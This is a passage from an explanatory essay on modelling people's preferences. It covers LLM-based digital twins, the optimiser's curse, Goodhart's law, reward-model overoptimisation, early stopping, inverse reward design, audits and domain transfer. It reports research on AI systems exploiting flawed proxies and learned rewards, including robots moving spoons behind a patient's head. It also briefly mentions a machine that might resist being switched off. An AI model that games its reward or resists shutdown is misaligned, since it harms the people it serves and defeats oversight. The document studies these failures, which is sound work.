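The size of a correlation can also depend on whether it is computed across questions or across people. According to Peng and colleagues, the interview study computed its correlations across questions for each person, and they were much higher. But because most people agree with some statements more than with others, a twin that gave the average person's answer to every question could correlate well with someone across questions without containing any information about how she differs from other people. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability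 of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, computed both kinds and found the same pattern. Correlations across questions were medium to large, while most correlations across people were below 0.30.

In both papers, the twins also differed too little from one another. For 154 of the 164 outcomes in the 19 studies, the twins' answers varied less than the people's. On average, the full twins' answers were closer to those of the uninformed language model (0.175 of the scale away) than to those of the people they were supposed to imitate (0.252 away). A twin's answer therefore seems to come mostly from the language model's general expectations, with a small adjustment for the person.

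Twins are not a reliable substitute for a group either. Their average answer to a question was typically about a third of a standard deviation away from the human average. Peng and colleagues calculate that this is about as inaccurate as averaging the answers of ten people.

### New experiments, new dates and other kinds of evidence

The earlier tests relied mainly on well-known surveys and experiments, which may have been described in the language model's training data. Peng and colleagues therefore used both published experiments and new ones. When an option is already selected, people tend to keep it. The twins showed this tendency strongly in a classic experiment, but not in a new one designed to produce it. They also failed to reproduce the decoy effect, which made the diner lean towards the Xi'an noodles. A language model may therefore score well on a famous experiment only because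 its training data included the results.

Zhang and Ma tested whether six language models would reproduce the effects observed in human participants in 16 experiments about biases. The models reproduced between 5 and 11 of them. In one task, people estimate the number of African countries after seeing an arbitrary number, which pulls their estimates towards it. Three of the models gave the correct answer, 54, in at least 93 per cent of cases. In another, about 45 per cent of people typically refuse a vaccine, while five of the models refused it in 0.2 to 9.4 per cent of cases.

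Removing a person's biases from her twin helps show what she really wants only if her own preferences replace them. The twins' answers, however, are closer to those of the uninformed language model than to those of the people they imitate. In the 19 studies, the twins' answers were also more favorable to hiring by algorithm than people's own answers, and they rated targeted advertising as less intrusive. An assistant that used such a twin to decide what a job applicant would agree to would probably overestimate her tolerance for automated screening.

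Peng and colleagues tried to improve the twins by replacing the original language model, GPT-4.1, with newer ones, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-4.1 still gave the best results overall, with the randomness in its answers reduced to a minimum, but the average correlation was only 0.23. Twins built on Centaur, a version of the Llama language model that other researchers had trained specifically to predict human behaviour, did worse than those built on GPT.

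This is limited evidence against Centaur's ability to generalise. Peng and colleagues point out that the underlying Llama model may have been too weak, that their format may not have suited Centaur, and that their questions differed from its training data. They describe that data as cross-sectional, meaning it covers many people but doesn't follow each of them through a series of studies. A model can learn from such data how people in general respond to an experiment, but get little training in inferring one person's next answer from her earlier ones.

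Personal information was more useful when closely related to the questions. Zhang and Ma asked twins to complete a questionnaire on the "Big Five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Twins given only the person's most relevant other answers did nearly as well as those given all of them, and clearly better than those given only demographic facts. This fits the weak results in the 19 studies, where the new questions were often far removed from the old ones. Even 500 answers on other subjects don't replace answers related to the new questions.

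Some real answers from the new domain can also help. Zhang and Ma used a quarter or half of the participants to estimate how far the twins were off on each personality question, then corrected the other participants' twins by that amount. This almost eliminated the difference between the average trait scores of people and twins. But it hardly improved the correlations across people, because subtracting the same amount from every twin's answer doesn't change which twins score higher than others.

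Zhang and Ma used a survey that had questioned the same people repeatedly during the COVID-19 pandemic, and gave language models the date or information about what was happening at the time. The models usually recognised this information, but it made little difference to their predictions. With DeepSeek V4-Flash, for example, accuracy stayed between 76.5 and 77.0 per cent. People's attitudes on these questions may have barely changed, which would have left little for the models to detect. Still, the results give no reason to think that giving an old twin today's date makes it current.

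A twin that learns from what people have already written could spare them from answering 500 questions. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave four language models people's Facebook posts and had them complete a 60-question personality test as those people. The models' predictions were not consistently better with the posts than without any text, and adding more posts did not reliably reduce the error. When the researchers supplied a person's actual personality scores instead, GPT-4 could turn them into consistent answers, especially for extraversion and neuroticism. For GPT-4, at least, the main difficulty seems to be working out what a person is like from their posts.

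The predictions were better for people near the middle of a trait than for those at the extremes. For extreme scorers, the models often predicted values close to the average, or did well at one end of the scale and badly at the other. Peng and colleagues similarly found that twins were more accurate for people with moderate political views than for those with strong ones. This is a problem for using twins to make choices for people, because a person with unusual preferences needs a model of her own and is likely to get a worse one. A person with typical preferences would lose little if the assistant chose what most people like.

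## What happens when an approximate model is maximised

In the tests on real people, someone other than the model's user chose the options to ask about. But an agent who uses a model to find the tenant a flat searches the market himself and takes the flat with the highest score. A flat can score highly because she would like it or because the model overrates it, so his search favours both kinds. A model that predicts well on ordinary options can therefore still lead to bad choices.

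### Why the highest score tends to be too high

Suppose ten flats are each worth 5 points to the tenant, and each of the agent's estimates is equally likely to be one point too high or one point too low. His estimates are right on average, but the highest is 6 unless all ten are too low, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance of happening. So he almost always promises her 6 points when she will get 5. This is an example of the optimiser's curse, which means that the option that looks best is usually worth less than its estimate, even if no estimate is biased.

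The tenant is disappointed, but she has lost nothing, because no other flat was better. She does lose if the agent's errors are larger for some flats than for others. Suppose he also has a flat that he knows well and correctly scores at 7. The other ten are of an unfamiliar kind, and his estimates for them are 3 points too high or too low. He scores each of the ten at 8 or 2, almost always finds an 8, and rents it to her. She loses 2 points, or 100 euros a month, because that flat is really a 5. With only one unfamiliar flat, he would have made this mistake half the time, so searching more of them makes it more likely.

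The remedy is to trust a score less the noisier it is. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the case in which true values and errors both follow bell curves and the errors average zero:

expected true value = average value + (score − average value) × V ÷ (V + N)

V is the variance of the true values and N is the variance of the errors. If flats are worth 5 points on average with a variance of 1, and the errors for unfamiliar flats have a variance of 9, an unfamiliar flat that scores 8 has an expected value of only 5.3. The familiar flat's score has no error, so its expected value stays at 7 and the agent now picks it.

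A low average error does little to prevent a bad choice when an agent searches many options. Suppose a model is exactly right about all but one of a million flats. The best flat is worth 10 points, and the model gives the exception 12 points when it is worth only 2. The average error is a hundred-thousandth of a point, and a test on randomly drawn flats would almost certainly find nothing wrong. But an agent that searches all million flats will choose the exception, and the tenant will lose 8 points. The average error alone would guarantee a regret of at most one point only if it were below a millionth of a point. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) make the same point about learned reward functions in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. Maximising such a function changes which situations come up, so accuracy on the training data doesn't ensure good behaviour.

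### What happens to features the proxy leaves out

The economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." One reason is that the measure has random errors, and another is that it leaves out something that matters.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a machine that maximises a proxy containing only some of them. The person is better off with more of any attribute, and the proxy rises with more of any attribute it contains. Resources are limited, so at some point raising one attribute means lowering another, and no attribute can fall below its minimum.

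Their first theorem is that if this process settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly without changing the proxy, and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy. The proxy would therefore not yet have reached its maximum.

The theorem applies to a machine that can freely trade one attribute for another. An agent choosing among three existing flats can't do this, so the flat he picks may be quiet even if his proxy leaves out noise. But an architect designing a flat to maximise floor area within a budget will cut back on soundproofing until there is none left.

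Driving an attribute to its minimum isn't always harmful, as an example from Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* shows. The true value of a state is x + y, where x might be happiness and y beauty. Neither can be negative, and resources allow only states in which 2ˣ + 2ʸ is at most 20. Beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is x alone. Maximising the proxy gives y = 0 and x = 4.25, for a true value of 4.25. That is below the best possible value, 6.64, which is reached when x and y are both 3.32, but well above the lowest possible value, 0.

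| Starting point | Value at the start | Highest value on the way | Value when x is at its maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 3, y = 3 | 6 | 6.58 | 4.25 |
| x = 2, y = 2 | 4 | 6 | 4.25 |

(The third column assumes that the optimiser leaves y alone until the resources run out.)

From either start, value first rises because unused resources can go to x. Then it falls, because each further gain in x requires giving up more y than the last. The last step is the most wasteful, since lowering y from 1 to 0 raises x by only 0.08. Someone who starts at (3, 3) ends up worse off than they began, while someone who starts at (2, 2) ends up slightly better off. Both end 2.4 points below the best possible state. Neth calls this shortfall the ideal proxy loss, which is another name for regret, and points out that finding out the true values is worthwhile only if doing so reduces value by less than the shortfall.

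### When maximising a proxy does harm

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem is that a condition Neth calls Compactness holds exactly when any incomplete proxy can do unlimited damage, provided that the omitted attributes can fall far enough. Compactness means that, for any level of value, the states that reach it within the available resources, ignoring the minimums, form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, anyone who keeps changing the world in one direction must eventually run out of resources or fall below that level.

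The first of Neth's two objections is to the proviso about how far attributes can fall. His example satisfies Compactness, yet someone who starts at (2, 2) gains from maximising x, because y can't fall below zero. If y could fall to −1, the final value would be about 3.3 and that person would lose too. Compactness therefore doesn't establish that a proxy will do harm in a particular case.

Neth's second objection is that Compactness excludes any utility function with a lower limit. If nothing can be worse than −10, then every state is at least that good, and the set of such states is unbounded because attributes can fall for ever without using up resources. But a proxy can do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. To show this, he uses an S-shaped function to rescale the values in his example to between 0 and 1, keeping their order. Compactness then fails, but maximising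 x still leads from (3, 3) to a worse state.

He proposes two conditions to replace it:

- **Minimal Balance:** in every state with the highest possible true value, at least one omitted attribute is above its minimum.
- **Actual Balance:** some omitted attribute is above its minimum at the start, and every possible state in which it is at its minimum is worse than the start.

Minimal Balance and the first theorem together imply that maximising the proxy never reaches the best state. Actual Balance implies that maximising it ends in a state worse than the start. In the example, Minimal Balance holds from both starting points, but Actual Balance holds only from (3, 3).

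Minimal Balance is easy to accept. Neth compares the attributes to parties who bargain over a fixed budget, and a fair settlement is unlikely to leave every absent party with nothing. The condition can fail when the omitted attributes aren't worth what must be given up to get them. If a gym in the building would add more to the rent than the tenant would pay for it, her ideal flat has no gym, and a proxy that leaves out gyms does no harm. Even when the condition holds, it doesn't imply much, because few people who use a proxy expect to reach the best possible state, and the shortfall may be tiny.

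Actual Balance, the condition that would justify leaving things alone, is much more demanding. It requires that no possible gain elsewhere could make up for the loss of the omitted attribute. If the resource limit in Neth's example rises from 20 to 200, maximising x from (3, 3) raises the value from 6 to 7.64, so Actual Balance fails. The regret still grows from 2.4 to 5.65, because the best possible value is now 13.29. If the true value is x times y instead of x plus y, Actual Balance holds under either limit, because without any y the value is zero however large x becomes.

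Actual Balance is therefore plausible for attributes that nothing else can replace, such as running water in a flat, and doubtful when more of something else can make up for the loss. A modeller has to check whether it holds for each omitted attribute separately, which is hard for attributes nobody has thought of.

Both conditions have the advantage of not depending on how strong preferences are. Minimal Balance refers only to the best states. Actual Balance needs only a ranking, which may have gaps, so it suits people whose preferences are incomplete. But this also means they can't be used to work out how large the loss is. On Neth's squeezed scale, going from (3, 3) to the end lowers the value by barely 0.01, compared with 1.75 on the original scale. The results also cover only where the process ends, not how soon the value starts to fall.

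### Overoptimisation of learned reward models

Gao and colleagues measured what happens as developers of language models search harder for answers that a learned reward model scores highly. This required far more judgements of answers than they could afford to buy from people, so they replaced the human judges with a large reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and called its scores the "gold" reward. They used the large model's judgements of 100,000 pairs of answers to fit and check smaller proxy models.

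They then maximised the proxies in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. In reinforcement learning, the language model itself changes through trial and error until its answers score highly. The researchers measured how far each method had moved from the original language model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and used its square root, d, as the distance. The gold reward followed these curves:

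- best-of-n: d × (α − β × d)
- reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d)

The coefficient α describes the initial gain, and β describes how quickly the proxy stops being a good guide. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. With best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at d = 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers. At d = 4, or the best of about 24 million, the gain has disappeared. Gao and colleagues found the best-of-n curve using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

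Larger proxies and more data gave better results, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. Random error can't explain the fall in gold reward, because with errors like those in the formula above, a higher score always means a higher expected value. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the proxy will keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

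Some newer methods train the language model directly on people's judgements, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve found for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold reward. Correcting for length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse.

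Gao and colleagues found no equally clear rule for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their theory, the values of possible answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the developers have M comparisons between pairs of answers. Any method that stays within a divergence of K can raise the expected value by at most

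σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM))

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. With p at 1 and no limit on K, 600 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.8 standard deviations, and 300,000 allow 5.2. So 500 times as much data raises the ceiling by little more than a third. The formula also suggests how far to optimise, since there is nothing to gain from letting K grow beyond the logarithm.

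In the experiments, a reward model with 70 billion parameters stood in for the human judges. The highest gold reward grew roughly with the square root of log M, which accounted for 95 to 99 per cent of its variation across data sets of different sizes. The evidence for the square root is weaker than the evidence for slow growth in general. With the smallest proxy, log M alone fitted almost as well as its square root when the judgements were error-free (99.0 per cent, compared with 99.2), and slightly better when they contained random errors.

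The theory explains why the gain has a ceiling but not why it turns into a loss. In the proof, the proxy is the expected true value of each answer given all the comparisons, so it already corrects for the optimiser's curse. The answer that maximises such a proxy is, on average, as good as its score. Real reward models lack this property, which is why the curves fall.

These curves don't measure how well a language model serves people, because every experiment used another model in place of the people. Gao and colleagues note that the curves also leave out the gap between what human judges approve and what they want.

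*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) considers a far more capable machine with a fixed objective that scores only outcomes. A machine that knows nothing about the world or its designer's wishes is useless but harmless, like an untrained robot that falls over. A very capable machine that maximises an arbitrary objective may rearrange the world into something worthless. The paper calls a result catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold between those of these two outcomes. Under the paper's conditions, a sufficiently capable machine produces catastrophes for nearly any objective a designer could specify, because a safe objective would require an impractical amount of information about the designer's preferences. Limiting the machine's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still gives valuable results. The conclusion depends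 on the assumption that almost all outcomes are close to worthless, which is more plausible for a machine that can remake the world than for one that chooses flats.

### Stopping early

Since the true value often rises before it falls, one remedy is to stop optimising before the fall. Karwowski and colleagues work out when to stop in problems that involve sequences of decisions. They represent each plan as a point whose coordinates record how often the plan takes each action in each situation. The possible plans form a solid with flat faces, and each reward function corresponds to a direction in it. An optimiser moves straight in the proxy's direction until it reaches a face. It then has to slide along the face, which may take it away from what the person wants.

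Suppose the true direction is at most an angle θ from the proxy's. An optimiser moving at an angle φ to the proxy's direction is then at most φ + θ from the true one, so the true value can't fall as long as φ + θ is no more than 90 degrees. The optimiser can check this by measuring how much the proxy rises per unit of distance. It should stop when that rate drops below sin θ times the rate from moving straight in the proxy's direction.

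The same geometry applies to Neth's example. The directions "more x" and "more of both" are 45 degrees apart, and the sine of 45 degrees is 0.71. From (3, 3), the optimiser increases x alone until the resources run out at x = 3.58. Going further would gain only 0.55 of x per unit of distance, which is less than 0.71, so it stops there, at a value of 6.58. Someone who wrongly believed the angle to be at most 10 degrees would continue until the value had fallen to 5.67, below the initial 6.

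Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in simulated grids, trees and random environments, with proxies made by mixing the true reward function with a random one. Without early stopping, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the experiments. It never did when they used the rule with the correct angle θ. But stopping early lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because the rule stops optimisation as soon as the reward might start to fall under any reward function within that angle of the proxy. That is a large loss to accept to prevent a fall that happened in about a fifth of the experiments, although it may be justified where a fall would be disastrous. The user also needs an upper limit on θ, and estimating it requires an independent way of judging true value, such as asking experts.

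Neth considers a simpler rule, which is to stop when things seem to be getting worse. This rule doesn't use an angle, but someone has to notice the decline, which is hard if the model omits attributes that nobody can measure. The damage may also appear late or be caused by something else, and a machine might resist being switched off.

### Replacing the proxy as it fails

The user can change the target instead of stopping for good. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the value that a little more of it adds, relative to the resources it uses. When the optimiser in Neth's example reaches (3.58, 3), y is one and a half times as sensitive as x. If the user makes y the proxy and stops when x and y are equal, the value reaches its maximum of 6.64. They prove that a version of this works for any number of attributes. At each step, the proxy contains the most and the least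 sensitive attributes, and the machine keeps all the others constant.

The proof also requires Compactness, but Neth's main objection is practical. To choose the next proxy, the user has to know how much every attribute matters at every step, and someone who knew that would have little need for a proxy. Keeping the omitted attributes constant is no easier, because the machine needs information about what they are. Without a restriction of this kind, a machine may sacrifice a huge amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if this is possible, only switching the machine off at once guarantees against a loss.

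Developers of language models can replace the proxy without knowing any sensitivities, by collecting new human judgements of the latest answers and refitting the reward model. Gao and colleagues calculate that covering a distance d in k rounds instead of one would add β × d × log k to the gold reward. They extrapolate this from their curve for reinforcement learning, assuming that α and β stay the same in every round. The new judgements help with unfamiliar answers, but by the same calculation they don't reduce the losses from random error that α reflects.

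### Treating an instruction as evidence

People often state an objective with particular circumstances in mind. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) gives the example of a self-driving car whose designers wrote its reward function for clear weather. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a machine should treat such a function as evidence of what its designers want, and interpret it in light of the setting they wrote it for. The key assumption, as *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) states it, is that designers tend to choose reward functions that lead to good results in that setting.

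Suppose the tenant tells the agent to find her the cheapest flat. The agent thinks she is equally likely to care only about rent or to mind commuting as well. The cheapest flat near her work is worth 5 points to her either way. A flat an hour away is cheaper, and is worth 7 points to her if she cares only about rent but 1 point if she also minds commuting.

If she had seen only flats near her work when she gave the instruction, "the cheapest" and "the cheapest nearby" would have meant the same flat to her. Her words would then contain no information about commuting, and the probabilities would stay at 50 per cent. The distant flat would have an expected value of 4, so the agent should choose the nearby one or ask her. If she had seen both flats, and chose between the two instructions by the noisy-choice rule with β at 1, she would say "the cheapest" with a probability of 88 per cent if she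 cared only about rent, and 2 per cent if she minded commuting. The agent should then be 98 per cent sure that she cares only about rent, and rent her the distant flat.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues combine this inference with cautious planning in new settings, and report that doing so can reduce the side effects of badly specified reward functions. The method protects the tenant only if the agent has considered that she might mind commuting. If every objective he considers is about rent alone, he will send her to the distant flat with complete confidence. Getting instructions for several settings helps, because an objective that works in all of them leaves fewer settings where it could fail.

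### Penalising unfamiliar options

The agent can also be pessimistic and deduct points from scores he has little evidence for. If he subtracts 6 points (twice his typical error) from the scores of unfamiliar flats, an 8 becomes a 2, and he rents the tenant the familiar flat, which scores 7. According to Aouad and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues proved in 2023 that a system that maximises the best-fitting reward model can fail where one that maximises a pessimistic estimate succeeds, as long as the data cover the relevant options well enough. Aouad and colleagues also cite work from 2023 to 2025 in which pessimistic adjustments, or combining several reward models, reduced overoptimisation.

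For language models, this penalty commonly grows with the divergence from the original model. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping training early and didn't raise the gold reward reached at any given divergence, though they warn that this may depend on their settings. Divergence is a crude measure of unfamiliarity, because a language model can change a great deal without affecting the reward, and a small, targeted change can do a lot of damage.

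Another cautious method is to choose at random among the best-scoring tenth of ordinary options. If one of 1,000 flats is a disaster that the model rates highest, the agent picks it 1 per cent of the time instead of every time. But he usually misses the best flat as well.

Pessimism has a similar drawback. An unfamiliar flat that is really worth 10 points would score 13 or 7 before the deduction and 7 or 1 after it, so it could never beat the familiar flat. The deduction also works only if the agent can tell which options are unfamiliar. If his records leave out street noise, a flat above a nightclub looks just like the quiet ones he has let before, so he deducts nothing. Combining several models doesn't solve this if they all rely on the same records.

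## What justifies trusting a model in one domain and not in another

Deducting points from unfamiliar options protects the tenant only if the agent can trust the model's scores for the other options. To justify that trust, the agent needs an argument for letting the model choose for this tenant among these options. At least one premise of that argument has to be about these options, so an argument that is sound for flats in the suburbs can fail for flats in the city centre.

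### A limit on the model's errors

Suppose that the model's score for every flat on offer is within e points of the tenant's true utility. The agent rents her M, the flat with the highest score, while the best flat for her is B. Then

true utility of B − e ≤ score of B ≤ score of M ≤ true utility of M + e

so M is worth at most 2e less to her than B. A small recovery error therefore guarantees a small regret, provided the error is small for every option on the menu and not just on average.

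In the earlier example, Model 1 was never wrong by more than one point, so the tenant's regret could be at most two points. It was actually one. If the top flat's score is more than 2e above every other score, that flat is certain to be the best. With e at 1 and scores of 10, 7.5 and 4, the agent can therefore rent her the first flat knowing it is the best, but he can't be sure of that if the scores are 10, 9 and 4.

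The guarantee may no longer hold once a new option is added. For Model 2, e was zero when only flats A and B were on the market. Adding flat C raises e to 10, so the guarantee then allows a loss of up to 20 points. The agent can keep a weaker guarantee by leaving C off the menu. She then gets a flat within 2e of the better of A and B, where e is again zero, and misses only whatever C would have added. This is sensible if C is an oddity, but she could lose a lot if C is a bargain.

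The proof takes one line, so nearly all the difficulty is in finding e. Nobody observes true utilities, and one badly scored flat is enough to make e large.

### What an audit can establish

Counting mistakes is easier than measuring e. Suppose the agent draws 300 pairs of flats at random from those he expects to handle, notes which flat the model ranks higher in each pair, and asks the tenant which is better. All 300 answers match the model's rankings. If the model were wrong about 1 per cent or more of such pairs, the chance of this would be at most 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9 per cent. The agent can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below 1 per cent. At the same confidence, n matches without a mistake put the upper limit on the error rate at about 3 ÷ n, so a limit of one in a thousand takes about 3,000 matches. A single mistake among the 300 would raise the limit to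 about 1.6 per cent.

The size of the domain makes no difference to this calculation. The million flats with 20 yes-or-no features form about 550 billion pairs. The tenant would need nine years to build an exact model by ranking all the flats, but she can check a model by answering 300 questions in 50 minutes.

Real audits rarely give such clear results, because a tenant who chooses with some noise will sometimes contradict even a perfect model. An error rate also doesn't measure how serious each mistake is. If the worst possible mistake loses her 8 points, an error rate below 1 per cent means an average loss of less than 0.08 points, or 4 euros a month. But if the error rate is exactly 1 per cent, someone who relies on the model for 100 independent choices has a 63 per cent chance of at least one mistake, which may be an acceptable risk when choosing a flat but not when deciding on an operation.

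The most important condition is that the later choices come from the same source as the sample. The philosopher Parker (2020) writes in *Model Evaluation* that a good result in a direct test supports any model more strongly if the sample is large and can be treated as a random sample of the intended uses. Suppose a tenth of the tenant's later choices involve houseboats, which the audit left out. The model may be wrong about all of them, so the upper limit on its error rate rises from 1 per cent to 10.9 per cent. An audit of random pairs also does not cover an agent who searches the whole market for the highest score, because his search picks out the flats that the model overrates.

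### How far a good record carries over

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove a limit on a model's error in a new domain where nobody has yet checked its answers. For them, a domain consists of a probability distribution over cases and a rule that gives the right answer in each case. Here a case is a pair of flats, and the right answer is the flat the tenant prefers. The model comes from some class of models, such as all those that add up weighted features. Apart from an allowance for sampling error, the result is

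error in the new domain ≤ error in the old domain + D + λ

- The **error in the old domain** is the share of pairs there that the model gets wrong, which an audit can estimate.
- **D** measures how differently the two domains test the models in the class. Take any two of these models and find how often they disagree in each domain. D is the largest gap between the two frequencies that any two models produce. (The paper writes it as half of a quantity called the HΔH-divergence.)
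- **λ** is the combined error, old plus new, of the one model in the class for which this sum is smallest. It is small if a single model could do well in both domains.

Suppose every model in the class predicts that the tenant takes the larger of two flats if each extra square metre adds less than some threshold to the monthly rent. In the suburbs, an extra square metre adds 0 to 10 euros, with all amounts equally common, and the tenant always takes the larger flat. The agent concludes that her threshold is 10 euros, but it is 11.

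He now wants to use the model in a district where an extra square metre costs between 0 and 12 euros. Models with thresholds of 10 and 12 never disagree in the suburbs, but they disagree on a sixth of the pairs in the new district. No other two models differ more in how often they disagree in the two places, so D is 17 per cent. The old error is zero, and λ is also zero because a threshold of 11 is right everywhere. The theorem therefore limits the new error to 17 per cent, and the actual error is 8 per cent. If prices in the new district ran from 10 to 20 euros instead, D would be 100 per cent, and the theorem would not limit the new error even though the model made no errors in the suburbs.

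The proof compares the agent's model with the best joint model, the one that defines λ:

1. In the new domain, the agent's model can be wrong only where it disagrees with the best joint model or where the best joint model is itself wrong.
2. The two models disagree in the new domain at most D more often than in the old one.
3. In the old domain they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreements there are no more frequent than their two error rates added together.
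4. Adding these up gives the old error of the agent's model, D, and both errors of the best joint model, which make up λ.

D ignores irrelevant differences. If the flats in the new district differ from the old ones only in the colour of their front doors, and no model in the class uses colour, D is zero. The agent can also estimate D from descriptions of flats alone, without asking the tenant anything. To estimate a closely related measure, Ben-David and colleagues suggest training a program to tell old cases from new ones. If even the best program in the class does hardly better than chance, the domains are close. Finding the best program is computationally intractable for most classes, so in practice they use an approximation.

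But the sampling allowance can be very large. For an additive model with 20 weights and 10,000 pairs from each domain, the published formula adds 80 percentage points at 95 per cent confidence, which makes the limit useless. Reducing the allowance to 5 points takes about 4 million pairs. The theorem is therefore more useful for identifying what can go wrong than for guaranteeing a model's accuracy.

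The descriptions also contain no information about λ. Suppose the new flats are close to parks and cafés, so that the tenant cares less about space there and would pay only 5 euros for an extra square metre. D is still 17 per cent, because the descriptions haven't changed. But no single threshold fits her in both places, and λ is 42 per cent. The agent's model is now wrong about 42 per cent of pairs. Ben-David and colleagues say openly that their approach presupposes a model that does well in both domains. (The forecast intervals for lottery experiments depended on a similar assumption, that the new group of subjects is comparable with the old ones.)

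### What stays fixed when circumstances change

A modeller who knows why the tenant makes her choices may have reason to expect λ to be small. The economist Trygve Haavelmo illustrated the idea in 1944 with the example of a car. On a flat, dry road, someone could measure exactly how the car's top speed depends on throttle pressure. Those measurements would predict speeds well until an engine part wore out or somebody replaced it, but the laws governing the engine's parts would still hold. Haavelmo called a relationship autonomous to the extent that it survives changes elsewhere in the system.

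In 1976 Robert Lucas used the same idea to criticise how economists evaluated government policies. His objection, now known as the Lucas critique, was that people act partly on what they expect the government to do, so a pattern estimated under one policy may disappear when the policy changes. The usual response is to estimate things the policy doesn't change, such as people's tastes, and use them to predict how people will behave under the new policy. The simulation of a cut in Danish car taxes used this approach.

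The tenant's search for a flat shows the difference. Suppose the flats she views are equally likely to have any value from 0 to 10 points, and the effort of each viewing takes away 0.45 points. She should keep looking until another viewing is no longer worth the effort. If R is the lowest value she should accept, the average gain from one more viewing is (10 − R)² ÷ 20, which equals 0.45 when R is 7. So she takes the first flat worth 7 points or more. Then video tours reduce the effort of a viewing to 0.05 points, and R rises to 9. An agent who has learned the rule "she accepts anything worth 7 or more" will sign her up for a flat worth 7.5, although continuing to look would be worth 9 to her. If he had learned her tastes and the effort of a viewing separately, he could have updated the effort and predicted the new rule.

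The computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim have worked out when such a transfer is valid, a problem they call transportability. The modeller draws a diagram of what causes what and marks where the two domains may differ. The modeller then applies Pearl and Bareinboim's rules to determine whether findings from the old domain, combined with what can be observed in the new one, are enough to answer the question.

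In the simplest case, the domains differ only in how common some condition is. Suppose that when somebody offers Ana a chocolate bar at work, she takes it 80 per cent of the time if she is hungry and 30 per cent otherwise. She is hungry on 20 per cent of afternoons, so she accepts 40 per cent of offers. In a new job with an earlier lunch, she is hungry on 60 per cent of afternoons. If we reweight the two rates, we predict that she will accept 60 per cent of offers there (0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 30). This calculation is valid if the new job affects her choice only through hunger. If her new colleagues also tease people who eat chocolate, the prediction is wrong, and we couldn't learn that from the records of her old job.

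Invariance is the best reason for using a model on a kind of option that nobody has tested. McFadden's team relied on it when they assumed that travellers would give a minute's walk to a train the same weight as a minute's walk to a bus. But the assumption comes from knowledge about causes, and we know little about what causes human tastes. Tastes can also change, as Bob's and Alice's did.

### Rewards that fitted by coincidence

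*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) shows what can happen when a modeller has a lot of data but no such knowledge. The researchers used three simulated robot tasks with known reward functions: reaching a target, feeding a patient and scratching an itch. They used the known rewards to determine which of two movements was better, and trained a neural network to learn a reward function from 52,326 of these comparisons. They then trained one robot to maximise the learned reward and another to maximise the true one.

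| Task | New comparisons the learned reward got right | Success when maximising the learned reward | Success when maximising the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward gave a higher score to the bad behaviour it had produced than to the good behaviour produced by the true reward, so poor training of the robots doesn't explain the failures.

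In the feeding task, the reward should depend on the spoon's distance from the patient's mouth. Nearly all the movements in the data approached the mouth from the front, where this distance equals the spoon's position along a front-to-back line with the mouth at zero. The network learned to reward a lower position, so the robot moved the spoon towards the patient's head and even behind it, where the position is negative and the score is higher still. Distance from the mouth is the invariant quantity, and position can stand in for it only in front of the face.

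An audit with more movements of the same kind wouldn't have caught this, because the two quantities agree on all of them. Some learned rewards in the study were more than 99 per cent accurate and still led to bad behaviour. In the reaching task, performance improved drastically when the researchers removed joint angles and speeds, which don't affect the true reward, from the network's input. They could do this only because they already knew which inputs mattered. With a real patient, a designer can safely assume that the person doesn't want soup spilled on them, but much of what people want from a flat or a job is less obvious.

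### Adequate for which use

The same model can be good enough for one use and useless for another. Parker argues that evaluators should ask whether a model is adequate for a purpose, instead of whether it is true or how accurate it is overall. She distinguishes a model that is adequate in a single instance, because using it there achieves the purpose, from one that is adequate for a type of use, because any use of that type is very likely to achieve the purpose. McFadden's model was adequate in the single instance of forecasting the railway's share of journeys. That success doesn't show that it was adequate for that type of use, particularly as his team had misjudged how far people would walk.

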